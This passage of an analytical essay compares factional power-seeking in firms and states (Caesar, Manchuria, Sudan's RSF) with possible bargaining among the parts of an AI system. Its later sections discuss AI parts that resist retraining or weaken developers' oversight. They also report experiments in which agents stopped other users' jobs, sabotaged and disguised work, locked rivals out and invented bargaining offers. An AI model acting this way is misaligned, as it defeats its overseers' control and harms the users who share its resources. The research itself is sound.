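A chief executive who enjoys running a large company may expand it too much, even without bargaining among its divisions. This *empire-building* is the usual explanation when companies spend spare cash on poor investments. Scharfstein and Stein note that it doesn't easily explain why money goes to the wrong division. At any given size, a chief executive who wants an empire should still want a valuable one. A company's excessive size may therefore reflect its chief executive's ambition, while persistent transfers to weak divisions point more toward rivalry among divisions. Units in the conglomerate studied by Glaser and colleagues invested more than comparable independent companies, but this alone doesn't show that rivalry among the units made the company grow.

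In Scharfstein and Stein's model, internal rivalry makes the company smaller, because investors who expect it to misallocate capital provide less. The managers look for leverage outside the company, as the third link in the argument about power-seeking requires, but their speaking engagements build their personal reputations and bring the company nothing.

Headquarters may also respond to conflict by restricting growth. Hoang and colleagues found that when companies saw serious conflicts of interest with a division's managers, they tended to limit the division's investment to the cash it generated. Many conglomerates have also shrunk or disappeared. Of the 165 in Scharfstein's sample, only 53 were still independent and diversified by 1994. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and other companies had acquired nearly all the rest. Investors had several reasons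 to want these changes, so the figures don't show how much rivalry contributed.

Some evidence suggests an effect in the other direction. Among companies whose divisions produced many investment proposals, 94% regularly moved funds to the best opportunities, compared with 75% of those whose divisions produced few. Competing for capital may encourage managers to search harder for opportunities outside the company. If headquarters chooses well among their proposals, the company grows because it has found good investments, which a single owner would also have wanted it to make.

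The windfalls are more likely to have led to wasteful expansion, since each unit had reason to spend before the others did. Even so, the conglomerate put only 19% of the money into internal investment. The extra spending also went into plant and equipment, which a manager can't take to another job. Running a larger unit might help her get a better job, but a manager mainly interested in leverage would have had more reason to seek clients or personal publicity. The managers seem to have wanted the capital for its own sake, and they used the influence they already had to get it.

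## Factions within states

A division manager can't take a factory with her when she leaves. A general may be able to take an army with him, and sometimes a province, so states are a better place to look for members who expand abroad to strengthen their position at home. But a faction that conquers something and later fights its partners may have had other reasons for the conquest. Three questions help to sort the cases:

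1. Did the faction itself control what it acquired abroad?
2. Could it use this against its partners at home?
3. Is there evidence that it sought it for that reason?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, the gains were portable and improved the faction's fallback. The third question, about motive, is by far the hardest to answer.

### Caesar in Gaul

Around 60 BC, Julius Caesar made a private pact with Pompey, Rome's most successful general, and Crassus, one of its richest men. As consul in 59, Caesar obtained land for Pompey's veterans and better terms for tax collectors whom Crassus supported. Caesar himself received a five-year command over northern Italy, the coast across the Adriatic and southern Gaul, with four legions of up to about 5,000 men each. By 50 he had conquered the rest of Gaul, roughly modern France and Belgium, and commanded about ten legions.

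The Senate could in principle replace Caesar, but in practice he controlled the army and most of the profits. He had raised several of the legions himself before the Senate agreed to pay for them. According to Plutarch, Caesar's creditors refused to let him leave for a post in Spain in 61 until Crassus guaranteed 830 talents of his debts, or about 20 million sesterces. A decade later, Caesar reportedly paid 1,500 talents for the support of one consul. According to Suetonius, the land for his new forum in Rome cost more than 100 million sesterces.

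Caesar could also use all this at home. In December 50 BC the Senate voted by 370 to 22 that both he and Pompey should give up their commands, but the presiding consul ignored the vote. Caesar then offered to keep only two legions, and later only one, until he could be elected consul again. He wouldn't give up his last troops first, because his opponents could then have done as they liked with him, which is the problem with an agreement that itself shifts power. They refused his offers. In January 49 he crossed the Rubicon, the boundary of his province, with one legion, and by the middle of March Pompey had left Italy.

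Debt and a wish for glory would be enough to explain Caesar's early campaigns in Gaul, as they were for those of many other Roman governors. Plutarch thought Caesar had long intended to bring Pompey down and used the Gallic wars to train his troops and build his fame, but Plutarch wrote about a century and a half later and knew that the two men had gone to war. When the Gallic wars began in 58 BC, Pompey was Caesar's ally and was married to his daughter. She died in 54 and Crassus in 53, by which time Caesar had already overrun most of Gaul.

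Caesar did have enemies from the start, though. He had used force to pass laws in 59, and some senators talked of prosecuting him. An army and a long command offered protection from them, whatever happened with Pompey. Historians disagree about how much he feared a trial. There is therefore stronger evidence that he wanted leverage when he refused to give up the army than when he decided to conquer Gaul with it.

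### The Japanese army in Manchuria

Unlike Caesar, whose partners had voted him his command, the Japanese officers who conquered Manchuria (now northeastern China) acted against their government's orders. Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of conquests that nobody in the capital had authorized, describes how they did it.

In 1931 the Kwantung Army, a Japanese force of 10,400, guarded a railway and a leased territory that together covered about 3,700 square kilometers. Two of its staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, planned to seize all of Manchuria, an area of about 985,000 square kilometers with 30 million people. When Tokyo sent a general to stop them, they brought the invasion forward nine days to September 18, and Itagaki had the general entertained at a restaurant until he passed out. That night a Kwantung Army lieutenant blew up a section of the railway, and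 the conspirators blamed Chinese troops.

The cabinet decided the next morning to contain the fighting, but failed. Manchuria's ruler, Zhang Xueliang, had about 250,000 soldiers but had told them not to resist, and by February 1932 the Kwantung Army had taken all the main cities. The fighting killed 2,530 Japanese. In March the conquerors proclaimed a new state, Manchukuo, which was independent in name but run by the Kwantung Army.

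The army therefore controlled what it had won. It is less clear whether this improved its fallback. In October 1931 rumors spread in Tokyo that the Kwantung Army might secede and set itself up in Manchuria. Ishiwara is believed to have sent a telegram threatening to do this if the government kept interfering. Secession was an outside option, and the conquest gave the army territory in which to use it. The central army authorities took the threat seriously enough to investigate. But the Kwantung Army would have been badly exposed without Japan's support. It had asked for reinforcements from Japanese forces in Korea within hours of the first explosion, and the Soviet Union had about 100,000 troops east of the Urals.

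Most of the pressure on the cabinet came from inside Japan. The conquest of Manchuria was popular, and the party that had tried to restrain it lost 127 seats in the election of February 1932. A secret society of army officers had attempted coups in March and October 1931, the second with plans to kill the prime minister and the foreign minister. One of the emperor's advisers worried that success in Manchuria would convince some officers that they could do the same at home. The army also had leverage that did not depend on Manchuria, because by law the military had to approve the army and navy ministers, and the cabinet could fall if either resigned.

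Ishiwara's aims mostly concerned foreign policy. He expected a great war with the United States, wanted Manchuria's resources for it, and thought that the Soviet Union would take the region if Japan didn't. The officers in the secret society wanted both a more forceful policy in Manchuria and a totalitarian government in Japan, but they may not have wanted one for the sake of the other. *Planning for War*, a study of Japan's elite staff officers, raises the more ordinary possibility that wars brought promotions. The army did promote Ishiwara ahead of most of his classmates afterward, and Itagaki later became war minister.

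Since 1907 the army had planned for war against Russia and the navy for war against the United States, and the two services competed for money. A long new frontier with the Soviet Union gave the army a better argument for its share of the budget. Yet Anderson's account gives little sign that Ishiwara was trying to gain on the navy, and the enemy he had in mind was the United States, the same as the navy's. Radicals in both services also opposed the civilian cabinet. Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi had tried to put the military under stricter civilian control, and in May 1932 young army and navy officers together stormed his residence and killed him.

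### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) come closest to a yes on all three questions, although part of their wealth came from inside Sudan. President Omar al-Bashir formed them in 2013 from militias that had fought for his government in Darfur, in western Sudan. He used them partly as a counterweight to the regular army, which might have overthrown him. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded them.

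In 2015 Sudan joined the Saudi-led war in Yemen, and many of the troops it sent came from the RSF. According to press reports at the end of 2018, up to 14,000 Sudanese militiamen were fighting there. In late 2017 the RSF also took over the Jebel Amer gold mines in Darfur, and a company belonging to Dagalo's family traded in gold. In April 2019, just after the army and the RSF removed Bashir, Dagalo said the RSF had put more than $1 billion into Sudan's central bank. He said the money came from its troops' pay abroad and from gold and other investments.

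The mines were already in Sudan, so seizing them strengthened the RSF and weakened its rivals without bringing the country anything new. The pay from Yemen and the ties to Gulf governments that came with it did come from outside.

The RSF controlled both, so it could pay its own men, which made it hard for the army to absorb. Dagalo became deputy to General Abdel-Fattah Burhan, the head of the army, who led the country after Bashir's fall. In October 2021 the two men pushed civilians out of the government. A framework agreement in December 2022 called for merging the RSF into the army. The army wanted this done in about two years, and Dagalo wanted about ten. The army and the RSF began fighting on April 15, 2023.

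Dagalo's insistence on a slow merger is good evidence that he valued an independent force as protection against his partners. It is weaker evidence of why he pursued the gold and the Yemen contracts, since both paid very well. In *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (ABC News, 2026), former American official Cameron Hudson describes the RSF as a largely tribal alliance that runs on financial incentives. The decision to send troops to Yemen was Bashir's, and the RSF became stronger abroad because he, as its patron, wanted protection from the army.

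The war was still going on in late November 2026. It had killed nearly 60,000 people, though aid groups think the toll may be much higher, and displaced about 13 million. The army had retaken the capital, Khartoum, in 2025 and was moving toward Darfur. Hendawi (2026) reported in *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* that this advance was slow and that the RSF was making small gains in the southeast. United Nations experts and others say the United Arab Emirates backs the RSF, but the Emirates deny this.

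The RSF's own commanders now also have resources they can take with them if they leave. ABC News reported that senior officers were changing sides almost every week under an amnesty and taking hundreds of fighters with them. One who left in October accused Dagalo of concentrating power among his relatives. Alan Boswell of the International Crisis Group attributed the defections to divisions within the RSF and to the resources behind the army's efforts to lure commanders away.

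### Expansion by agreement

In all three cases, a simpler explanation than leverage is that factions help one another expand because each benefits. Snyder (1991) gives the best-known version in *Myths of Empire*, which covers Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. He argues that great powers so often expand until it ruins them because of *logrolling*, the trading of political support. Several groups each have a narrow interest in part of an aggressive policy, such as colonies, a larger fleet or protection from foreign trade. None can get its own project adopted alone, so they back one another's.

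Suppose an army, a navy and a group of exporters decide by majority vote which projects the state funds. The army and the navy each have a project that is worth 12 to the service proposing it and costs the state 15, and the three groups share the cost equally.

| Projects adopted | Army | Navy | Exporters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The army's only | 7 | −5 | −5 | −3 |
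| Both, after a trade of votes | 2 | 2 | −10 | −6 |

The navy and the exporters would vote down the army's project if it were voted on alone. If the army and the navy trade votes, both projects pass and the state expands twice, at a loss. The trade does not depend on any faction's fallback. The army would want its project just as much if it could never break with the navy and had no use for the conquered land on its own.

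This explains waste, but Snyder also wants to explain why expansion often harms the expansionists themselves. The groups need everyone else's support for their projects, so they argue that the state can be safe only if it expands. They claim that conquests pay for themselves, that attack is easier than defense, and that threats make other countries back down. In time, many of them come to believe these claims. In the example, if foreign resistance raises the cost of each project from 15 to 21, the army and the navy each lose 2, and they may not notice until it is too late. One of Snyder's cases is Ishiwara, who thought that America was bound to fight Japan, yet expected it to do nothing while Japan conquered, piece by piece, the resources it would need for the war.

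Snyder expects the worst results where a few concentrated interests dominate politics. *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)* (2012), a political scientist's commentary on the book, argues that none of these groups may want a war, but their demands add up to a policy more belligerent than any of them would have chosen.

The same conquest can fit both theories, so the useful evidence is about how it came about and what happened around it.

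| What to look at | If factions trade support | If a faction prepares for a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' attitude beforehand | They back the project and get something in return | They oppose it or try to match it |
| Form of the gains | Budgets and offices inside the state will do | Something the faction can hold and use alone |
| Timing | Expansion is fastest while the coalition is secure | Expansion speeds up as a break becomes likelier |
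| Effect of guaranteeing the faction's share | Little change | Expansion slows |

The last row would be the most informative, but history rarely runs the experiment.

On the other rows, Caesar's conquest looks a good deal like logrolling. His partners gave him the command in 59 as part of an exchange. They met again in 56 and made another, which extended Caesar's command and gave Pompey Spain and Crassus Syria. Crassus used Syria to invade the Parthian Empire to the east, where he and much of his army died in 53. That invasion is hard to explain as preparation for a break with Caesar without guessing at Crassus's plans, but it is what one would expect when partners approve one another's wars. The timing also fits logrolling. As the break approached in 51 and 50, Caesar finished subduing Gaul, spent his money on politicians in Rome, and did not start another conquest.

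Caesar's bargain gave him an army that he could march on Rome, while Pompey's veterans received their farms and the tax collectors their refund. Even when factions trade support in good faith, one of them can gain a portable resource that changes the next negotiation. Sudan's deployment to Yemen seems to have worked the same way. Bashir hoped for money and goodwill from the Gulf, but the deployment also gave the RSF its own income.

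Logrolling explains Manchuria less well, at least in 1931, because the cabinet received nothing for the conquest and tried to stop it. A trade between the services is easier to see in August 1936, when the government adopted a program that endorsed both the army's ambitions on the continent and the navy's wish to advance south.

Anderson's explanation for cases like Manchuria, the third offered here, is that governments often can't control people far away who disagree with them. He found 251 successful expansions by great powers since 1816 for which he could tell who gave the order. In 55 of them, or 22%, he concludes that people on the spot acted without authority from the capital. These unauthorized expansions were less common where the territory had a telegraph station, and where taking it risked trouble with another strong state. Leaders in the capital can't have agreed to these conquests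 in advance as part of a trade, though they may have accepted them afterward for the sake of their coalition.

Officers may seize territory without authorization for reasons other than gaining leverage. Those on a frontier may see dangers that look small from the capital, or want fame. Their government can also refuse to accept what they have taken. In September 1919 the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio led disgruntled Italian soldiers into the Adriatic port of Fiume to claim it for Italy. The move was popular at home, but Italy's allies rejected it, and the Italian government signed a treaty in November 1920 that made the city independent.

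### Rulers who keep their armies weak

Many of the states whose rulers most fear their own generals are bad at fighting abroad, though they should be among the most aggressive if rivalry between factions regularly made states expand.

Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that merit-based promotion, realistic training, freedom for commanders in the field and information sharing all help an army win wars, but also help it seize power. A foreign invasion usually gives a ruler some time to react, but a coup can be over in hours. So a ruler with weak political institutions and a history of trouble with the army will tend to guard against coups first, even with a dangerous enemy across the border.

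The ruler is like the law partner whose colleague courts loyal clients. Suppose a well-trained division would be worth 12 to the state in war and 20 to its commander in a struggle for power. If the two split the surplus equally, the ruler loses half the difference, or 4, by allowing the division to exist. The commander would like to build it, but the ruler can block it by controlling the training and choosing who commands. Here the ruler's fear of the commander's leverage makes the state weaker abroad.

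South Vietnam is Talmadge's main example. Its first president, Ngo Dinh Diem, faced a threatened coup in 1954, an assassination attempt in 1957, a failed coup in 1960 and the bombing of his palace in 1962, before a coup succeeded in 1963. He and his successors moved officers frequently so that they couldn't build a loyal following, and the promotion system worked against competent officers. Diem and a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, kept separate chains of command for the paratroopers, marines and rangers, so that if one force rebelled, the president could call on the others. In the first half of 1969, during the war, 66% of the army's maneuver battalions did no training, and only 4% trained for a month or more.

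The exception was the 1st Division, which was stationed near the border with North Vietnam and became about as professional as the forces it faced. It was also the division farthest from the capital, so it was of little use for a coup. In the example, if distance cuts the division's value in a power struggle from 20 to 2, the ruler gains 5 by training it properly.

Talmadge presents the comparison with North Vietnam as a first test of the theory. American protection also gave the South less reason to build a capable army, so fear of coups wasn't the only cause. But Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, extends the argument to Iran and Iraq during their 1980–1988 war. Saddam Hussein kept Iraq's Republican Guard mainly to protect the regime in the war's first years, and turned it into a large offensive force only after serious defeats in 1986.

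A faction may also choose to stay at home. After the bargain of 56 BC, Pompey had an army in Spain, but he governed through deputies and remained near Rome. He had official duties there, including overseeing the city's grain supply, but he was also close to the politics that would decide his future. He conquered nothing with his command, whereas Caesar, a member of the same coalition, used a similar one to conquer Gaul. Models in which internal conflict takes effort away from external conflict predict that factions will commonly stay at home.

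In African regimes since independence, rivals have competed for control of force mostly inside the state. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, asks why rulers in sub-Saharan Africa so often exclude whole ethnic groups from government when doing so can start a civil war. The people best placed to overthrow a ruler are the allies who helped him take power and share control of the army and police. No one in such a coalition can convincingly promise not to attempt a coup, so each side maneuvers to protect itself, and the ruler may purge his allies first. Using data on ethnic groups' access to power and on the people behind coups and rebellions, Roessler finds that exclusion lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. In the first three years after a purge, a ruler's former allies and their ethnic group were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had shared power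 at the top. Rulers presumably purge the allies they have most reason to fear, so the purge may not account for all of that increase.

A Peace Research Institute Oslo review of Roessler's later book describes members of these coalitions building personal networks inside the security services because they can't trust one another. This is a dangerous way to seek leverage, but they seek it among the state's own soldiers rather than abroad. Another review, of *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, reports that a government and its challengers are more likely to share power when both have a strong capacity to threaten each other, which makes rebellion less likely and a coup more likely. This supports the claim that a better fallback brings a larger share, but not the claim that the easiest way to get one lies abroad.

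Sudan combines both patterns, since Bashir built up the RSF to balance the army. According to research by Erica De Bruin that Talmadge cites, such counterweights make coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent. But the RSF helped the army remove Bashir, which shows that a ruler who builds up one member of a coalition to weaken another can end up threatened by both.

### The trouble with famous conquests

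Caesar, Ishiwara and Dagalo are well known because they acquired something large and then a government fell or a war broke out. Choosing famous cases like these nearly guarantees finding that the faction could use its gains at home. It leaves out generals who conquered a province and handed it to their government without a dispute, as well as those who never went on campaign.

If 5 of every 100 states with rival factions conquered a neighbor, compared with 10 of every 100 states without them, divided states would be half as likely to do so. A writer who collected only conquests by divided states would still have five plausible examples of rivalry causing conquest.

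Anderson's list of expansions reduces the problem because it includes obscure cases, such as small Pacific islands, that nobody would choose for their drama. However, it covers only great powers, and it excludes failed attempts because they often left little trace in the records. Anderson warns that the successes may be unrepresentative. Leaders also had reason to hide episodes in which they lost control, so the true share of unauthorized conquests may be higher than 22%.

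Data that include failures suggest that such episodes still happen, mainly in smaller states. According to figures from Dan Altman and Melissa Lee that Anderson reports, about one in five attempted conquests since 1950 may have involved soldiers acting without civilian orders. In April 1983, Nigerian troops under General Muhammadu Buhari seized several islands in Lake Chad against the orders of President Shehu Shagari. At the end of that year, a coup removed Shagari and made Buhari head of state. This is not a clear example of a faction gaining power at home through conquest abroad, because a few islands in a lake can't have added much to what Buhari could do without the president's consent. He already commanded the troops he used to take them.

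## Whether the parts of an AI system could compete in this way

Law partners, division managers and generals could all act on their own if cooperation ended, but the parts of a single mind may have no such alternative. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise this difficulty for the moral theories a person partly believes, which they say bargain only metaphorically. Since there may be no real disagreement point, meaning the outcome if bargaining fails, they suggest several to choose from.

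Suppose engineers built an AI system whose parts settled their differences by Nash's rule, using one of these disagreement points. If the parts could influence which options the system considered or how well it carried them out, the engineers' choice of disagreement point would determine what kind of leverage benefited a part.

### What a stipulated disagreement point would reward

An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt helps show this. Abdullah awards grants and is torn between a moral theory on which all sentient creatures matter and one on which only humans do. He has four applications, which have the following values under each theory.

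| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he finds the theories equally likely. He has no reason to fund the migraine research, because the disease program is better according to both.

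One candidate for the disagreement point gives each theory the value of its lowest-ranked option, which is −50 for the all-species theory and 0 for the humans-only theory. Nash's rule then selects the cash transfers, whose gains of 60 and 10 have a product of 600. The disease program comes second, with gains of 65 and 9 and a product of 585. If nobody had applied to do the migraine research, the disagreement point would be 10 and 0, and the rule would select the disease program. The migraine application therefore raises the humans-only theory's payoff from 9 to 10, even though that theory assigns the research no value.

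A part of an AI system in the same position would gain by giving the system options that the other parts hate. An option counts only if the system could carry it out, so a part might even gain by helping the system acquire dangerous abilities that no part wants it to use.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think an option like the migraine research shouldn't affect the choice. They suggest counting only options on the *Pareto frontier*, where no alternative is better for one theory without being worse for the other. This excludes the migraine research. But if the research were worth 10.1 on the humans-only theory, slightly more than the cash transfers, it would be on the frontier and the rule would pick the cash transfers again. A part of an AI system would therefore have to like the option the other part hates slightly more than any other option, which it could do if it can change its preferences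 before bargaining.

Another candidate is the *random dictator* point, where a lottery picks one theory, with chances that match Abdullah's confidence in each, and he does whatever that theory ranks highest. This gives him an even chance of funding the leaflets or the cash transfers, with an expected value of 15 under the all-species theory and 5 under the humans-only theory. Nash's rule then picks a lottery with a seven in nine chance of the disease program and a two in nine chance of the leaflets, which raises the expected values to about 16.1 and 7. The migraine research makes no difference, because neither theory ranks it highest.

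Under this rule, a part gains from being better able to do what it most wants. Suppose a new leaflet program is worth 30 to the all-species theory instead of 20. That theory's fallback rises from 15 to 20, and the rule gives it about 20.8 and the other theory about 5.5. If the fallback had stayed at 15, they would have got about 18.3 and 7. The all-species theory gains both from the better program and from the stronger bargaining position it brings, and the second gain leaves the other theory with less. Money, contacts and tools from outside could strengthen a part in this way.

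*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) proposes a similar disagreement point. Each theory is allotted a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and without a deal, each share is spent as its theory recommends. In one case, Jane is torn between a theory that favors creating more happy people and one that opposes having children. Without a deal, half of her money goes to a fertility program and half to contraception, and the two cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so the deal is to spend everything on nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues assign each theory a score of 3 with the deal and 0 without it.

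If the fertility program became twice as effective, the payoffs without a deal would be 5 for the first theory and −5 for the second. Nash's rule would then put about 23% of the money into fertility and the rest into nets, for payoffs of about 7 and −2.4. The second theory, which opposes having children, would accept this deal even though its payoff is lower than if Jane gave nothing, because its payoff would be lower still if the first theory spent its half alone.

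Abdullah could instead use a fixed outside standard, such as what would happen if he funded nothing. If both theories value that at 0, the rule picks the disease program whether or not anyone applies to do the migraine research. Adding options doesn't change the fallbacks, so the parts of an AI system would gain no leverage by doing so. They could still compete over what happens by default. For example, if some grants renewed automatically, a part could gain by getting the grant it prefers onto the list of renewals.

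Garrabrant needs a similar standard to set the zero point of each person's utility, and describes it as a default world. This world has to be achievable, so that everyone can do at least as well as zero at the same time. Everyone can always do at least as well as the worst-option point, but that point may not be an achievable world, because different theories' worst outcomes can come from different options. Garrabrant shows that, given a zero point and weights, one can scale everyone's utility so that maximizing the weighted total and helping the worst-off both lead to Nash's solution. The choice of default affects who gets what. In Garrabrant's example of a person who wants to save the world and play video games, the part that wants to play gets a third of the time if the default world gives it none, and 40% if the default gives it a tenth.

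### Parts with fallbacks of their own

Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* gives a reason to think that an AI's parts might have real fallbacks. It assumes that an AI's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. It also assumes that the AI has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and that this goal bargains with the others over how they will change. Finally, it assumes that outside incentives don't dominate the AI's behavior, but do affect the goals' bargaining positions and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

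Ngo concedes an objection to each assumption. People dispute whether AI systems understand their own situation, and the claim that their parts do is even more speculative. Ngo finds such understanding plausible for parts that amount to broad worldviews, and less so for smaller ones. The second assumption fails if training changes an AI's goals regardless of any bargain among them. Ngo replies that AIs may come to influence their own training by choosing the data, by controlling what they try out or think about while they learn, or by persuading the people in charge. As for binding agreements, an early version of an AI may be too simple to predict whether a later version will keep its promises.

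If Ngo is right about training, a part's fallback could be what training would turn it into without a deal. A simple part might then keep its influence among much more capable parts because it secured that influence early, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what Ngo does.

Ngo's example of the part that could warn humans fits the earlier analysis of threats. Suppose a warning would lead developers to retrain the AI, which would reduce the other parts' payoff by 20 and leave the human-aligned part's payoff unchanged. With equal bargaining weights, being able to warn them raises the human-aligned part's payoff by 10. This threat is more credible than the law partner's threat of sabotage, because a part that shares human aims may want to warn people anyway.

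The other parts lose 10, so they would be willing to give up as much as that to make developers less able to notice a warning or act on it. This would be external power-seeking caused by internal bargaining. But parts that fear retraining have a reason to weaken the developers' control even if no other part threatens to warn the developers. The rivalry also gives the human-aligned part a reason to protect that control.

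It is also hard to say which parts a network has. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* treats a network's output probabilities as a weighted geometric average of its parts' probabilities, and proves that the same output can come from any number of different parts. For example, a network that gives two answers equal probability could combine two parts that favor opposite answers 80 to 20, or two that favor them 99 to 1. The paper also proves that a part can gain from joining a group while one of its own subparts loses. So whether all of a network's parts have a reason to stay may depend on how finely one divides the network.

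Even real parts may have little chance to prepare for bargaining. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes preferences as inactive until something triggers them. For example, Bob's wish to be a good family member matters a great deal when he visits his parents but hardly affects his daily shopping. A part like this could acquire outside resources only if the opportunity arose while it was active.

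### Selection without planning

Parts could also come to seek power without any of them planning to. An AI may keep changing as developers train it or as it rewrites its own notes and instructions. If parts that gain influence are also better at keeping it, they will gradually take over whatever the designers have left free to vary. A small advantage is enough if it lasts. For example, a part that starts with 1% of the influence, and whose influence grows 1% faster per round than the other parts', will have half of the total after about 460 rounds.

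In this version, parts don't need to understand their situation, but designers must leave the relevant features free to vary. Training and testing can hold many of them in place. Parts can also gain influence inside the system without seeking anything outside it. Bob's guilt, for example, keeps a preference in his mind without acquiring anything for it. Selection leads to external power-seeking only when outside resources help a part survive. For instance, an AI agent's note to secure more computing time might persist because agents that follow it run longer and pass on more of their notes.

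A reader of *Coalitional agency* argues that selection favors cooperators instead, because well-coordinated coalitions can spot power-seekers early and destroy them. The reader's examples are the Persian and Roman empires, which respected local religions and customs and often kept communities that surrendered safer than they would have been if independent. But those empires also conquered enormous territories. In Münster's model, too, a group whose members have nothing to gain from fighting one another puts more effort into fighting outsiders. Selection for cooperation inside an AI system might therefore end the rivalry among its parts without making the system less expansionist.

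A more basic objection is that a mind isn't made up of several agents. One critic says the multi-agent view has long been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists and does little to explain people. The critic expects it to be no more useful for explaining agents built around a language model. Such a system may have separate components for memory and planning, but a memory store doesn't want anything. Defenders of the view point out that a group, such as a university's tea appreciation society, can be an agent without being stronger than its members. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the society's members have goals of their own, unlike a memory store.

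### Teams of AI agents

The objection is much weaker for teams of AI agents. Each agent can have its own accounts, tools and memory, and may be able to keep using them if cooperation stops, so its fallback is definite. Researchers can also change what an agent has and see how the others respond. The agents' goals may not conflict, though, because many teams are copies of one model working on the same task. Conflict is more likely when the agents work for different people.

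*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such teams in 77 scenarios with up to five leading models. In each scenario, several users wanted different things from a shared resource. The paper compared a team in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served all the users. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when the agents in a team could message one another.

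| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

The first two rows show how much of the best achievable value the agents produced. The third shows how often they booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they displaced. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

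When agents shared a computing budget, some interfered with one another. Those built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario, so the interference doesn't explain why teams did worse.

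Passivity explains more of the failures. As teams with a shared computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The personal assistants often placed a group order before reading the latest messages. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients that day, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded 95% of the time, more often than their coordinator. Each agent was still serving its own patient, so conflicting interests can't have been the main problem.

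These experiments therefore show that teams can waste a shared resource, but not that they do so to gain leverage. Paliskara and colleagues didn't vary what agents would get if cooperation broke down, and the agents couldn't get more of the resource from outside.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a fiercer conflict. Three copies of the same model each had instructions to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and disguised their own, and some locked their rivals out of the shared machine.

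An agent that locks out its rivals worsens their fallbacks, much as a law partner does by suing a colleague. But these agents started fighting because they wanted to finish their tasks and the machine could run only one version, not because they had a negotiation in mind. They also fought over access to something they already shared. The fights show that current agents can damage one another's positions when their goals conflict, but not that they do it to get a better deal.

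### What experiments have tested

Researchers have studied the links in this argument separately for AI agents, some much more than others. They have most directly tested the claim that a better fallback brings a larger share. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had small OpenAI models bargain over a house worth at least $225,000 to the seller and at most $235,000 to the buyer. They varied the strength of each side's position by changing its alternative to a deal and the time pressure on it.

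Prices hardly responded to the seller's bargaining position in the way theory predicts. When the models had background information about the house, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000 in both cases. For o4-mini, the weak seller got $235,000 and the strong one $226,300. Shah and colleagues changed alternatives and time pressure together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the fallback. In a version without unequal positions, o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people. Inventing an offer is easier than obtaining one, so agents that can bluff without being caught have less reason to acquire real alternatives.

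In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) report a related weakness in their agents, which could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the outcome.

AI agents seem to treat a clearly stated fallback as a minimum. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of one model represented three groups. One copy proposed a single plan, and any of them could veto it. In the final 120 votes, they approved all 37 plans that would benefit everyone. The other 83 plans would have left one group below its fallback, and that group's representative vetoed each of them.

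The proposers were less careful. In one game, a proposer with a fallback of 41 could have offered a plan that paid the three groups 57, 47 and 50, more than each would get without a deal. Instead it offered 77, 33 and 71. The second group, which had a fallback of 42, vetoed the plan, and the proposer got 41. When Ali showed proposers how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of successful deals rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. The experiment shows that a fallback can protect a member from a bad deal, but it doesn't show whether a better fallback would get that member a better deal.

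The second link is that members will act in advance to improve their fallbacks. Researchers have tested whether AI agents look ahead to the bargaining when they decide what to invest in, which is part of this link. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) let sellers adapt a product for one buyer. Adapting it cost the seller 8 and raised its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. Without a contract, the buyer could then offer almost nothing, since nobody else wanted the product. The table compares the agents, built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with people in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

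| Contract | Pairs of people in which the seller invested | Pairs of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Sale at a fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at 15 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |
| Buyer may buy at 15 or make a lower offer | 67.2% | 0% |

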